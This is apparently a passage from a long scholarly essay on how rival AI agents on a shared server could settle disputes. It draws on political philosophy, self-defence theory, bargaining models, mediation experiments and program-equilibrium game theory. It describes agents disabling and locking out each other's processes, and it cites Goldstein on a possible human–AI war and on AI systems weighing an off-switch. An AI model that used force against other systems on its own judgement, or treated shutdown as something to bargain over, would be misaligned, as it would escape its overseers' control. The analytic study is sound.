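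Everybody has this right to resist, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce it against everyone else, so in practice it decides which procedures other people may use on its clients. Nozick thinks the agency must compensate people who are disadvantaged when it forbids them to enforce their own rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* point out that he never says how much the agency would owe a reliable rival that it shut down for lack of proof of reliability. They also suggest that if people have a strong enough right against unreliable procedures, suppressing such a procedure may require no compensation.

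The dominant agency is still a judge in its own case, because it assesses its rivals' procedures by its own standards. Clients get a judge independent of both sides only where two evenly matched agencies set up a third party to decide. A security agent that has disabled every other agent on the server can enforce its judgement, but that judgement is no more impartial than before.

### Two Kantian views of machines

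Recent philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from Kant about how machines should behave. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, start from his ethics and distinguish autonomy from independence of human control. In their view, a truly autonomous machine acts for reasons coherent enough to explain its action. A good reason is good for anyone in the same position, so the machine must be able to believe that its action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Lying for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did it nobody would believe the lies.

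Hooker and Kim hold that an agent must not choose a plan that it is "rationally constrained to believe" interferes with another agent's plan. Plans have conditions, so a pedestrian who intends to cross the road if no car is coming loses no autonomy when a robot pulls her out of the path of a car. They also hold that coercion does not violate autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour, because they do not count such behaviour as a genuine exercise of agency. They call this the interference principle. Under it, a robot may grab the arm of someone stealing a phone, but may not lock a man in a closet to stop him cheating on his taxes, because that also prevents him from doing many legitimate things.

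Hooker and Kim do not discuss arbiters, but nothing in their principles requires an agent to consult one. If its reasons are coherent, it may judge for itself. On their account, blocking the builder's access to the shared library on the server would be like grabbing the thief's arm. Killing all the builder's processes, including harmless ones, would be more like using the closet. The builder's lock-out was also too broad, because it stopped the security agent from guarding against real intruders.

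The account has more trouble if both agents use narrow means. Suppose the security agent blocks only the rewrite, and the builder disables only that block. The security agent reasons that it may stop unauthorised tampering with its firm's services, while the builder reasons that it may remove an obstacle to authorised maintenance. Each could accept that everyone with the same reason should do the same. If each also reasonably thinks the other's plan is unethical, the principles allow each to coerce the other. Kant's problem of indeterminacy arises again here, because coherence tests one agent's reasons at a time, so two agents can both pass and still reach incompatible conclusions.

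The security agent might not qualify as autonomous. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. An agent that strikes only because its network produces a high suspicion score has given no reason that anyone could test. Hooker and Kim admit that building a machine that can give such reasons is daunting and may succeed only in limited domains.

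Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, starts from Kant's account of law. People may enforce duties of right against one another, such as the duty not to kill, but they may not enforce ethical duties whose application is open to dispute. A person must not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, even if she sincerely thinks it right, because public law has already determined the man's right to life. Wright thinks machines should similarly follow public law before any ethical theory. When two legal duties contradict each other, nobody can rightfully enforce either until a legitimate authority resolves the conflict. The authority may decide either way if it respects basic rights and can justify its decision rationally, and different jurisdictions may decide differently.

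Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to show how a program could represent such a conflict. The program receives the facts of a shooting by someone who was under attack and had tried to retreat. One rule forbids murder, and another permits force in self-defence. Either rule may give way to an exception, which makes four combinations. If neither gives way, the shooting is both forbidden and permitted, which is a contradiction. If both do, the program reaches no decision, a result it is instructed to exclude. Two consistent answers remain, one forbidding the shooting and the other permitting it, and the program has no basis for choosing between them. Wright resolves the case by drawing on established criminal law to write a self-defence exception into the rule against murder. The program then gives only one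 answer.

The server's rules would fit the same pattern. One might forbid tenants to stop each other's processes, another might allow them to stop an attack, and a public authority could rule that the second is an exception to the first. But the program in Wright's example assumes that somebody was under attack, which is what firm A and firm B dispute. Wright says that the facts in the example are somewhat stipulated and that a real machine would need other systems to establish them. If each agent used its own systems, the security agent would assume that the builder had attacked, and the builder would assume that the security agent had. Both could reason correctly from the same law, conclude that it permitted them to use force, and go on fighting.

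If the security agent may not enforce firm A's claim until an authority decides, the builder can finish rewriting the files in the meantime. A rule against enforcing disputed rights then favours whichever agent is already changing things. An authority could prevent this with an interim measure, a temporary order such as a freeze that holds until the dispute is decided, but it would have to issue the order before the rewrite ended.

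### When both sides defend themselves by mistake

In the original example, the security agent really had stopped the builder's processes, though the builder was wrong about why. Suppose instead that the security agent starts a routine scan that briefly locks some of the builder's files, just as the builder starts its rewrite. Each has good evidence that the other is beginning an attack, but both are wrong. When they move to disable each other in the same second, may each resist?

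Ripstein argues that in the state of nature, each agent in a dispute may be the judge in its own case, because it has only its own judgement to go on and no duty to defer to the other's. A record of who moved first would not settle who was the aggressor, because people can agree on the sequence and still disagree about whether the first move was wrongful. Under a legal system, at most one of the two agents can have been acting in justified self-defence, and the other has at most the excuse that it was mistaken.

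Moral theories of self-defence disagree about this case. If justification depends on the facts, neither agent was justified in striking, since there was no attack to stop. But each strike, once under way, is a real and unjustified threat to the other agent. Each agent therefore seems entitled to resist the other's strike, unless an agent that strikes by mistake loses the right to defend itself.

If justification depends on the evidence, both strikes were justified. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people may use defensive force only against a wrongful attack, because neither agent could then justify resisting the other's strike. Avoiding this result requires accepting either that reasonable evidence only excuses a mistaken defender or that people may sometimes resist justified force. Treating the mistake as an excuse is the simpler solution. It spares the mistaken defender blame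 and leaves the victim free to resist.

The dispute about McMahan's innocent twin, from the opening section, is also relevant here. If liability requires blame, neither side is liable. If taking a risk is enough, both firms are liable, and it would be natural to compare the risks. A firm whose agent strikes at the first sign of trouble should presumably bear more of the loss than one whose agent waits for strong evidence. The prerogative to favour one's own life is a much weaker reason to let both sides fight when only a firm's files are at stake.

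Even if both agents may resist at first, necessity limits how long they may continue. Once the security agent finds the builder's work order, or the builder learns that the lock came from a routine scan, a message may serve the same purpose as force. An agent that keeps fighting after that needs a new justification. Neither firm can make the other pay for losses from the first few seconds simply by showing that its own agent acted reasonably. They will have to agree on how to share the cost or ask a court to decide.

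## Can agents settle the dispute by bargaining or with a mediator?

Agents with no judge over them may still be able to avoid or end a fight by agreement. Game theorists have worked out when this is possible, mostly with states in mind, because no court can force a state to obey. Their models usually assume that each side pursues its own interests competently, so anger and stupidity cannot explain the fights that still occur in those models.

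### Striking first out of fear

Suppose that the security agent and the builder must each decide, at the same moment, whether to hold or to strike. If both hold, the night's work gets done and each scores 3. An agent that strikes while the other holds scores 2, because it is safe but has wrecked a useful neighbour, and its victim scores 0. If both strike, each scores 1. The security agent's score comes first in each pair:

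| | Builder holds | Builder strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Security agent holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Security agent strikes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If an agent trusts its neighbour to hold, it does better by holding, which brings 3, than by striking, which brings 2. But holding while the other strikes is the worst result, and brings 0. If the other agent holds with probability *p*, holding brings 3*p* on average, and striking brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding is therefore at least as good as striking when *p* is at least one half. Peace and war are both stable, because each agent holds if it expects the other to hold and strikes if it expects a strike.

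A promise to hold does little to help, because an agent that plans to strike would make the same promise. That agent scores 2 if its neighbour holds and 1 if its neighbour strikes, so it too wants the neighbour to hold.

On a server with many tenants, the fear can spread. Suppose 20% of the agents are hostile and always strike. Another 35% are cautious and strike once the risk of being struck exceeds 15%. The remaining 45% are peaceful agents with the scores in the table, so they hold unless the risk exceeds 50%. The hostile agents alone create a risk of 20%, which is enough to make the cautious agents strike. That raises the risk to 55%, and the peaceful agents then strike too, because they would score 1.35 on average by holding and 1.45 by striking. All the agents end up fighting and scoring 1, although 80% of them would have preferred peace.

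The cautious agents can be rational. An agent that guards a database nobody can restore, for example, might score about −4.7 if a neighbour strikes while it holds, which gives it a threshold of 15%. The same reasoning leads the other agents to strike if they believe that a fifth of their neighbours are hostile, even if no hostile agents exist. If the hostile share were 15% instead of 20%, both the cautious and the peaceful agents would hold.

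The chain depends on how badly an agent fares when it is attacked while holding. If good backups raised its score in that case from 0 to 1, it would do no worse than an agent that had struck back, and holding would never be the worse choice. A hosting company could provide such backups without judging any dispute.

### Why fight when a deal is cheaper?

Hobbes traced war to the lack of a common power. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this explanation is incomplete. Without a government, nothing stops states from using force, but fighting harms both sides whoever wins, so they should look for a settlement that both prefer to war. An explanation of war also has to show what keeps them from finding one.

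Suppose agents A and B want the same disk space, worth 100 to either. A would win a fight for it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 wide because the two sides together would lose 20 by fighting. Baliga and Sjostrom, in their survey of research on war, quote an older version of this argument, that both parties would gain if the expected loser paid off the expected winner.

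Optimism can eliminate the range of splits that both sides would accept. If each side believes it would win with probability 0.7, each expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and will not accept less. The two demands add up to 120, so no split of 100 satisfies both. Milder optimism still allows a deal, since both would accept 50 if each put its own chances at 0.6.

The two sides could try to correct their estimates by sharing what they know. But each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and Fearon points out that each also has a motive to misrepresent that information to get a better deal. If B has a hidden administrator account, it would like A to know that it is strong, but showing A the account may let A close it. B also has a reason to claim such an account when it has none, so A discounts B's claims. B may be able to prove its strength only by doing something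 that risks a fight.

The other main obstacle in Fearon's account is the inability to commit, which can cause a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins the disk space with probability 0.7. Each agent can then expect 60 from striking first, the same figures as in the case of optimism, but neither is mistaken. If they agreed to an even split, each would have a reason to break the agreement before the other did.

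Commitment also fails when the balance of strength is about to change. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6 tonight but only 0.2 tomorrow, after B's developer installs a better model. B can promise to leave A half of the disk space permanently. But tomorrow A could expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a fight, so B could take back most of what it had promised and A would still do better to accept than to fight. A may therefore prefer to fight tonight. Fearon argues that preventive war happens because the rising side can't commit to how it will act once it is stronger, and that its growing strength would not cause war if it could.

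Some things cannot be divided, such as an application that can run on only one backend. Fearon accepts indivisibility as a possible cause of war but doubts that it matters much, because the parties can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The backend tournaments fit this view, because they could pick a winner but not bind the losing clients.

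If the only obstacle is that the parties cannot commit to a deal, they need someone to hold them to the deal they make, without judging who was right. A hosting company could enforce it by locking the agreed permissions in place, even if the company knew nothing about self-defence.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. The backend experiment fits this view, since runs with the same model and the same orders ended differently.

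Bargaining can also end a fight on terms that reward the side that did wrong, and better information would not fix this. In the disk-space example, A gets at least 50 because it is likely to win, whether it was the aggressor or the victim. Firm B might accept such terms for one night's work and still want a court to rule that its builder was in the right.

### How far this applies to AI

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a future conflict between people and AI systems with comparable power and incompatible goals. He thinks both obstacles to a bargain would be unusually severe. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and many people would be overconfident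 because they expect AI systems to stay docile.

Two copies of one model would face less of this uncertainty, because they have the same abilities and weigh evidence in similar ways. Agents from different developers are closer to Goldstein's case. But even copies may have private information if their principals have given them different resources, such as access rights or a hidden backup.

Goldstein also expects the balance of power to shift quickly, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since gradual change leaves time to adjust a bargain. Some bargains cause the shift themselves. An AI system that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker, and it can't be sure that people will keep their side afterwards. The security agent would face a smaller version of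 this problem if a truce required it to give up its right to stop other tenants' processes, because the builder could then lock it out the next night at little risk.

His third worry is how far a fight will go once it starts. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, he argues that enemies limit their wars at lines that both recognise without discussion, such as a river or the use of gas. He models the choice between limited and total war as a game of the same form as the hold-or-strike game. With his numbers, too, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to show it. A recognised line gives each side reason to expect restraint from the other. But the line usually has to mean something to both sides, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians for an enemy to spare in return. Two agents on the same server are better placed, because both can recognise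 the difference between suspending a process and deleting its files, or between a shared folder and a private one.

Goldstein's remedies, which follow from his diagnosis, include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving the two sides more in common, and increasing trade so that both have more to lose. The last already exists in the server case, because firms A and B depend on the same library.

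### What a mediator without power can do

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator can partly overcome the problem of private information, even with no power to enforce anything. In the model, two parties contest a resource, and a fight destroys some of it. Each party privately knows whether it is strong or weak. If two parties of equal strength fight, each can expect half of what is left. A strong party that fights a weak one can expect more than half of the original resource, so it will reject an even split if it knows that its opponent is weak.

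In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) use a resource worth 100, of which 70 is left after a fight. Half of all parties are strong. A strong party that fights a weak one takes the whole 70, while two parties of equal strength get 35 each. A strong party can therefore expect (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5 from fighting an unknown opponent, so a standing offer of 50 will not satisfy it.

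The mediator asks each party in private whether it is strong or weak and then follows a fixed plan:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes 50 each.
- If one says strong and the other weak, it proposes 70 for the strong party and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and 50 each otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50 each with probability 1/2. Otherwise it gives up, and they fight.

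The mediator keeps weak parties honest by sometimes giving up. A weak party that tells the truth gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half of the time and nothing the other half, when the mediator gives up, for an average of 25. Its overall average is again 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying. If the mediator never gave up, lying would bring an average of 56.25, and every weak party would claim to be strong.

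Proposing 50 each can also keep the peace between unequal parties. The strong party could get 70 by fighting, but it doesn't know that its opponent is weak, because the mediator withholds what the weak party told it. When the strong party hears the proposal of 50, the chance that it faces a weak opponent is 3/7 and the chance that it faces another strong one is 4/7. Fighting would therefore bring it 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 on average, which is no better than accepting.

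Under this plan, the parties fight only if both are strong and the mediator gives up. The probability of that is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so they settle 87.5% of the time.

Hörner and colleagues prove that, for any values in their model, the best mediator achieves the same chance of peace as the best arbitrator, who can enforce a ruling. In this example, the arbitrator's best plan gives a strong party 62.5 and a weak opponent 37.5. The arbitrator has to enforce that ruling because fighting would be worth 70 to the strong party once it learned that its opponent was weak. The mediator's mixture of 70 and 50 also averages 62.5 for the strong party, which is willing to accept each proposal when it is made.

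Direct talks can do worse than mediation because nobody keeps a party's admission of weakness secret. If a weak party admits its weakness to a strong one, the strong party insists on 70. Honesty then brings a weak party an average of only (50 + 30) / 2 = 40, while a successful bluff against another weak party brings 70. Bluffing becomes unprofitable only if two parties that both claim strength fight 80% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the chance of a settlement from 87.5% to 80%. Diplomats can provide the kind of confidentiality the model requires by carrying messages between delegations in separate rooms, a practice that became popular with Henry Kissinger's missions to the Middle East in the 1970s.

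### Conditions for the result

A mediator does better than direct talks only in some circumstances. In the example, between about 40% and 57% of parties must be strong. If the share is higher, an even split is enough to prevent every fight, because a strong party is too likely to meet another strong one. If the share is lower, direct talks can do as well as the mediator. Hörner and colleagues compare mediation only with simple forms of direct talk, and leave open whether a very long exchange of messages could do as well.

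Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the parties are hiding. In this model, they hide their chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay studied a similar model in which the parties hide what a fight would cost them, and found that a mediator brings no advantage over direct talks. On the server, the first kind of secret might be a hidden administrator account, and the second might be how much a lost night would cost firm B.

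The mediator must also be impartial, keep what it hears confidential, and be able to commit to giving up on a settlement some of the time. The last condition is the hardest for a mediator who wants peace. When both parties report that they are strong, it would prefer to propose 50 each every time, but if the parties expect that, weak ones will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who cannot make this commitment may be no more effective than direct talks. A hosting company would struggle to make it, because it doesn't want its tenants to wreck the server. A program could do so more easily by following a published plan, provided that the parties can check which program is running.

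The arbitrator in the model can enforce its rulings but cannot force anyone to use it. A strong party expects 52.5 from fighting, so it would avoid an arbitrator who always ordered an even split. A court or hosting company with authority over both sides could impose that split in every case, and nobody would fight. The result therefore does not show that a mediator can replace an arbiter whose authority the parties cannot refuse.

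Tenants might all consent to give an arbiter that authority if they decide before knowing whether they will be strong or weak in a future dispute. At that point, each can expect 50 from an even split that the host always enforces, and about 48 from the best mediator. They could agree to compulsory arbitration when they rent the space and gain on average, although those that turned out strong would later regret it. This calculation treats their strength as fixed, so it doesn't cover whether the arrangement would tempt them to build up more.

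### Mediation with real people

Casella and colleagues tested the theory with 144 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. Half of the sessions used the numbers above. Participants first learned whether they were strong or weak. In one part of each session they sent messages directly to their opponents, and in another they reported to a computer that followed the optimal plan. The plan stayed on a screen that everyone could see.

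Confidentiality made people more honest. Weak participants admitted their weakness in 31% of cases when they talked directly to their opponents and in 57% when they reported to a computer mediator. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator. Participants settled 57% of disputes in direct talks and 55% with the computer, both far below the 87.5% that the theory allows. When other participants played the mediator without a fixed plan, the settlement rate was 50%.

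Some fights happened because weak participants claimed to be strong, which made the computer give up more often. But strong participants who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the proposals of 50. According to the theory, they had good reason to. If everybody tells the truth, a strong party that receives such a proposal is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Once some weak parties claim to be strong, its opponent is more likely to be weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect on parties that care only about their average winnings.

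AI agents might do worse than the participants on this point because they calculate better. Strong participants accepted just under 60% of the proposals of 50, but they would have accepted none if they had calculated exactly. A mediator for agents might do better with a simpler plan that lets each side learn the other's strength. In theory that plan achieves only 80%, the same as direct talks at their best, but a few lies do not make it collapse.

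### Meeting the same neighbour again

Firm A and firm B will also share the server tomorrow, which gives them another way to keep the peace. In the hold-or-strike game, two agents that trust each other have no reason to attack. The temptation is stronger if striking a neighbour that holds is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the striker gets the whole server. If the agents then meet only once, each does better by striking whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds and 1 instead of 0 if the other strikes.

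If two agents may meet again, each can make its behaviour depend on the other's, without a third party to judge or enforce anything. In the strategy called tit for tat, an agent holds at the first meeting and afterwards copies what the other did last time. A neighbour that strikes such an agent once and then holds scores 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it gains 1 now and loses 3 at the next meeting. Holding therefore does at least as well on average if the probability of another meeting is at least one third.

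A single mistake can ruin this arrangement. Suppose that on Monday the security agent mistakes a routine update for an attack and strikes, while the builder holds. On Tuesday the builder strikes back, and the security agent holds because the builder held on Monday. On Wednesday the security agent strikes back for Tuesday, and the builder holds. They keep alternating, and each averages 2 a day instead of 3. If mistakes recur, however rarely, each agent will strike on half of all days in the long run.

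Both agents are following the same rule, and both can say that they only retaliate. The builder counts Monday's strike as the first unprovoked one. The security agent believes it stopped a real attack on Monday, so it counts Tuesday's strike as the first. More retaliation can't settle this disagreement, because every strike looks like new evidence of hostility.

Agents can end a chain of retaliation by forgiving some strikes. If each ignores one strike in three at random, the chain stops as soon as one of them lets a strike pass, and a mistake leads to an average of three strikes, including the first. But an agent then has less to fear from striking, so keeping the peace is worthwhile only if the probability of another meeting is at least one half, instead of one third. An agent that attacks every day would average a payoff of 2 against a neighbour this forgiving, still less than the 3 it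 would get by holding. If the neighbour ignored more than two strikes in three, constant attack would be the better choice, at least for an agent that expects to meet it many times.

Admitting the mistake is quicker. If the security agent realises on Tuesday that the update was harmless, it can accept the builder's one strike without retaliating, and the feud ends on Wednesday. It could also apologise and restore the lost work before the builder strikes at all, much as some agents in the backend experiment apologised and removed their malicious programs. Restoring the work is more convincing than apologising, since an agent that attacked on purpose can also say it was sorry. But this works only if the agent realises it was wrong. If both sides still believe they were defending themselves, someone they both trust may have to tell them what happened on Monday, but that person doesn't need the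 power to punish either of them.

Tit for tat also assumes that each agent can tell what counts as an equal response. Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems could always do so, because an action by one may have no counterpart for the other. The security agent and the builder have a milder form of this problem. If the security agent stops one of the builder's processes but is itself protected from being stopped, the builder can't respond in kind, so it locks the security agent out instead. If the security agent regards the lock-out as worse than what it did, it will respond with something worse still.

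Finally, the agents have to recognise and remember each other. The builder may be a new copy each night, with no record of the previous night's truce. The firms can keep that record and pass it on, so each new agent inherits its predecessor's reputation. An intruder that opens a new account for every attack has no reputation to lose, and the threat of later retaliation will not deter it.

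## What could agents settle if they could read each other's programs?

An agent with no reputation to lose may still have a program that shows what it is about to do. Take the harder version of the hold-or-strike game, in which an agent that strikes a holding neighbour scores 4 instead of 2. The security agent's score again comes first:

| | Builder holds | Builder strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Security agent holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
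| Security agent strikes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As before, two agents that meet only once will both strike and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both held. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Now suppose each firm submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's text before it holds or strikes. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make peace stable. In his solution, both firms submit the same program: hold if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and strike otherwise. Both programs hold, and each firm scores 3. If firm B submits anything else, firm A's program strikes and firm B scores at most 1. The two copies form a program equilibrium, a set of programs that can read each other and in which no player gains by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) takes Tennenholtz's solution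 as its starting point.

Letting agents read each other's programs makes peace possible but does not rule out war. Two programs that always strike also form a program equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by holding against a program that will strike anyway. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that any stable pair of actions in the ordinary game remains stable when programs can read each other.

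Exact matching is also fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side adds even a comment to its program, the programs no longer match and the two sides fight. Two firms that each wrote their own peaceful program would also fight.

### Programs that look for a proof

A sturdier program, called here the strict program, checks what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will hold back. If it finds one, it holds back too, and otherwise it strikes. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) worked out the idea with provability logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Critch extended it to programs that can search only up to a limit.

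The strict program holds against a program that always holds, because it finds a short proof that its opponent will hold. It finds no such proof for a program that always strikes, since a sound proof system proves only true statements, and so it strikes. It never holds against a program that strikes, so no attacker can score 4 against it.

The outcome is harder to predict when the strict program meets a copy of itself. Each copy will hold only if it first proves that the other will hold, and the other copy has the same condition. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would strike.

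Both programs hold, provided the limit is large enough. The reason is a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *H* be the statement that both programs hold. If *H* has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and hold, and the proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' text. The argument then uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "If *L* has a proof, then *H* is true."

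1. Suppose that *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that *L* has a proof.
2. Combining that fact with *L* itself gives a proof of *H*.
3. A proof of *H* makes both programs hold, so *H* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if *L* has a proof, then *H* is true. That is exactly what *L* asserts, so these steps amount to a proof of *L*.
5. Since *L* now has a proof, steps 1 and 2 produce a proof of *H*. Both programs find it and hold.

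The prediction of peace is circular and self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement comes true without a contract or enforcement because each institution has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Firms A and B could sign such a statement about their agents if both agents follow that policy.

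Critch and colleagues say that two strict programs would agree in a fraction of a second if each tried a known proof first, instead of searching every possible proof in alphabetical order, which would take far too long. A harder problem is that the other agent may not be a short, simple program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

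### How peaceful-looking programs come to blows

The strict program strikes unless it can prove that its neighbour will hold. A firm might instead prefer a lenient program, which holds unless it can prove that the neighbour will strike. The lenient program never strikes a neighbour that would have held, so it seems better for keeping the peace.

Critch and colleagues show that two lenient programs strike each other once their limit is large enough. Löb's argument still works with "strike" in place of "hold", because a proof that both will strike would make both strike. Two institutions with lenient policies may therefore be at peace only because neither understands the other, and may start to fight once each can read the other's policy. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become readable to adopt something like the strict policy first.

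When a strict program meets a lenient one with the same limit, the strict one strikes and the lenient one holds. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a proof system of their own design. Their system treats "hold" and "strike" as labels, so swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns the strict program into the lenient one, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. The strict program never holds against a program that strikes, so it must be the one that strikes. It scores 4 and the lenient one scores 0, even if the firm that submitted the strict program wanted only protection.

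The most awkward case for self-defence is a pre-emptive program, which strikes if it can prove the statement "if I hold, the other will strike" and otherwise holds. In an exercise marked easy, Critch and colleagues ask what this program does when it meets one that always holds, and they answer that both hold. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, and that the pre-emptive program strikes everybody if the limit on its proof search is large enough. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the program proved the statement, it would strike, so "I hold" would be false and the statement would be true whatever the other program did. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof of the statement.

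This program goes wrong because "if" in formal logic does not express cause and effect, as it does when a human defender says "if I hold, he will strike". An agent that predicts consequences in some other way need not have this fault. Rules that use the logical "if" can also work well. For example, a program that holds when it can prove "if I hold, the other will hold" makes peace both with its copies and with the strict program. But it is hard to tell the good rules from the bad ones by reading them, as the published mistake shows.

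Duclaux and colleagues examined 12 programs, which gives 78 pairings if each program also meets its own copy, and settled 69 of them. The other nine remain undecided because they depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. In a typical case, the strict program meets a neighbour that will hold only because its own search for a proof failed. Before the strict program can hold, it has to prove that the search failed, and that proof may exceed its limit. If it does, the strict program would strike a neighbour that was about to hold.

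### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld's program uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability *e*, it holds back without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see what that program would do against it, and then does the same.

When firms A and B both submit this program, A's program will usually simulate B's, the simulated program will usually simulate A's, and so on. Each new simulation has a chance *e* of holding without starting another, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain holds, and each program before it copies the one it simulated, so both firms' real programs hold too.

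Suppose firm B instead submits a program that always strikes. Firm A's program holds with probability *e*, which gives firm B 4. Otherwise it simulates firm B's program, which strikes, so it strikes too, and firm B gets 1. Firm B's average score is 4*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 3*e*. It would have scored 3 with Oesterheld's program, so firm B gains nothing by attacking as long as 1 + 3*e* is at most 3, or *e* is at most two thirds.

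Firm B cannot escape this limit by striking only some of the time. If its program holds with probability *q*, then firm A's program holds with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and firm B averages 1 + 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*q*. When *e* is below two thirds, this average rises with *q* and reaches 3 when firm B's program always holds.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. With the same scores, tit for tat kept the peace if the chance of another meeting was at least one third, and his program likewise needs at least a one-third chance of a simulation. The simulation takes the place of the next meeting, so even agents that will meet only once can use the program.

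In practice, firms would choose a much smaller *e* than two thirds. Lowering *e* makes attacks less rewarding but takes more computing time. At 10%, a program that always strikes averages 1.3, and two copies of Oesterheld's program each run nine nested simulations on average. At 1%, the attacker averages 1.03, but the average number of simulations rises to 99.

The method also assumes that a program can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. If it could, it would hold back in the simulation and then attack in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about black-box tests, which deter an agent only if it can't distinguish them from real use.

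Oesterheld's program is less fragile than the exact-copy program, because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that it also makes a stable peace with programs that look for proofs. Firm A could therefore submit one design and firm B the other without having agreed on either.

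Simulation becomes a problem when a third tenant joins. A program that has to simulate two others, each with probability 1 − *e*, starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average. If *e* is 10%, that average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, solve this with a random signal that all the programs can read, so that simulations at the same depth stop together.

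### Too many ways to make peace

Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. A player's floor is the best score it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. In this game each firm's floor is 1, because a firm whose neighbour always strikes can do no better than strike back. Tennenholtz showed that if the players can jointly produce a result that leaves each of them above its floor, some set of programs can make that result stable.

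Some of the outcomes that the programs can settle on are lopsided. Suppose both programs act on a coin toss that both can see. On heads both agents hold, and on tails the builder strikes while the security agent holds. Firm A averages 1.5 and firm B averages 3.5. If firm B has submitted a program that accepts only this plan and otherwise strikes, firm A does better to go along with it than to fight and score 1. But firm A could also submit a program that accepts only the reverse plan, which would give firm A 3.5. If each firm submits a program that accepts only the plan favouring itself, the plans don't match, both agents strike, and each firm scores 1.

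Readable programs can therefore overcome the inability to commit, one of Fearon's two main causes of war, and still leave the parties fighting over the terms. Most people would probably choose 3 each in this symmetrical game, but more than one division may look fair between a large firm and a small one, or between an old tenant and a new one. DiGiovanni and Clifton say developers will need to coordinate on a target in advance or build programs flexible enough to accept several.

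Duclaux and colleagues counted the equilibria in a small case with eight programs, including the strict and the lenient one, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built. These equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both sides always cooperate and score 2. In the second, they never cooperate and score 0. The third contains a single mixed equilibrium in which they cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5.

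They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. The share was 97.5% in one of three variant libraries, and 95.9% in the original library when the researchers resolved the undecided pairings the other way. This suggests that agents could often reach peace by trial and error. But each of the eight programs can only cooperate or defect, so none could hold out for a lopsided bargain like the coin toss.

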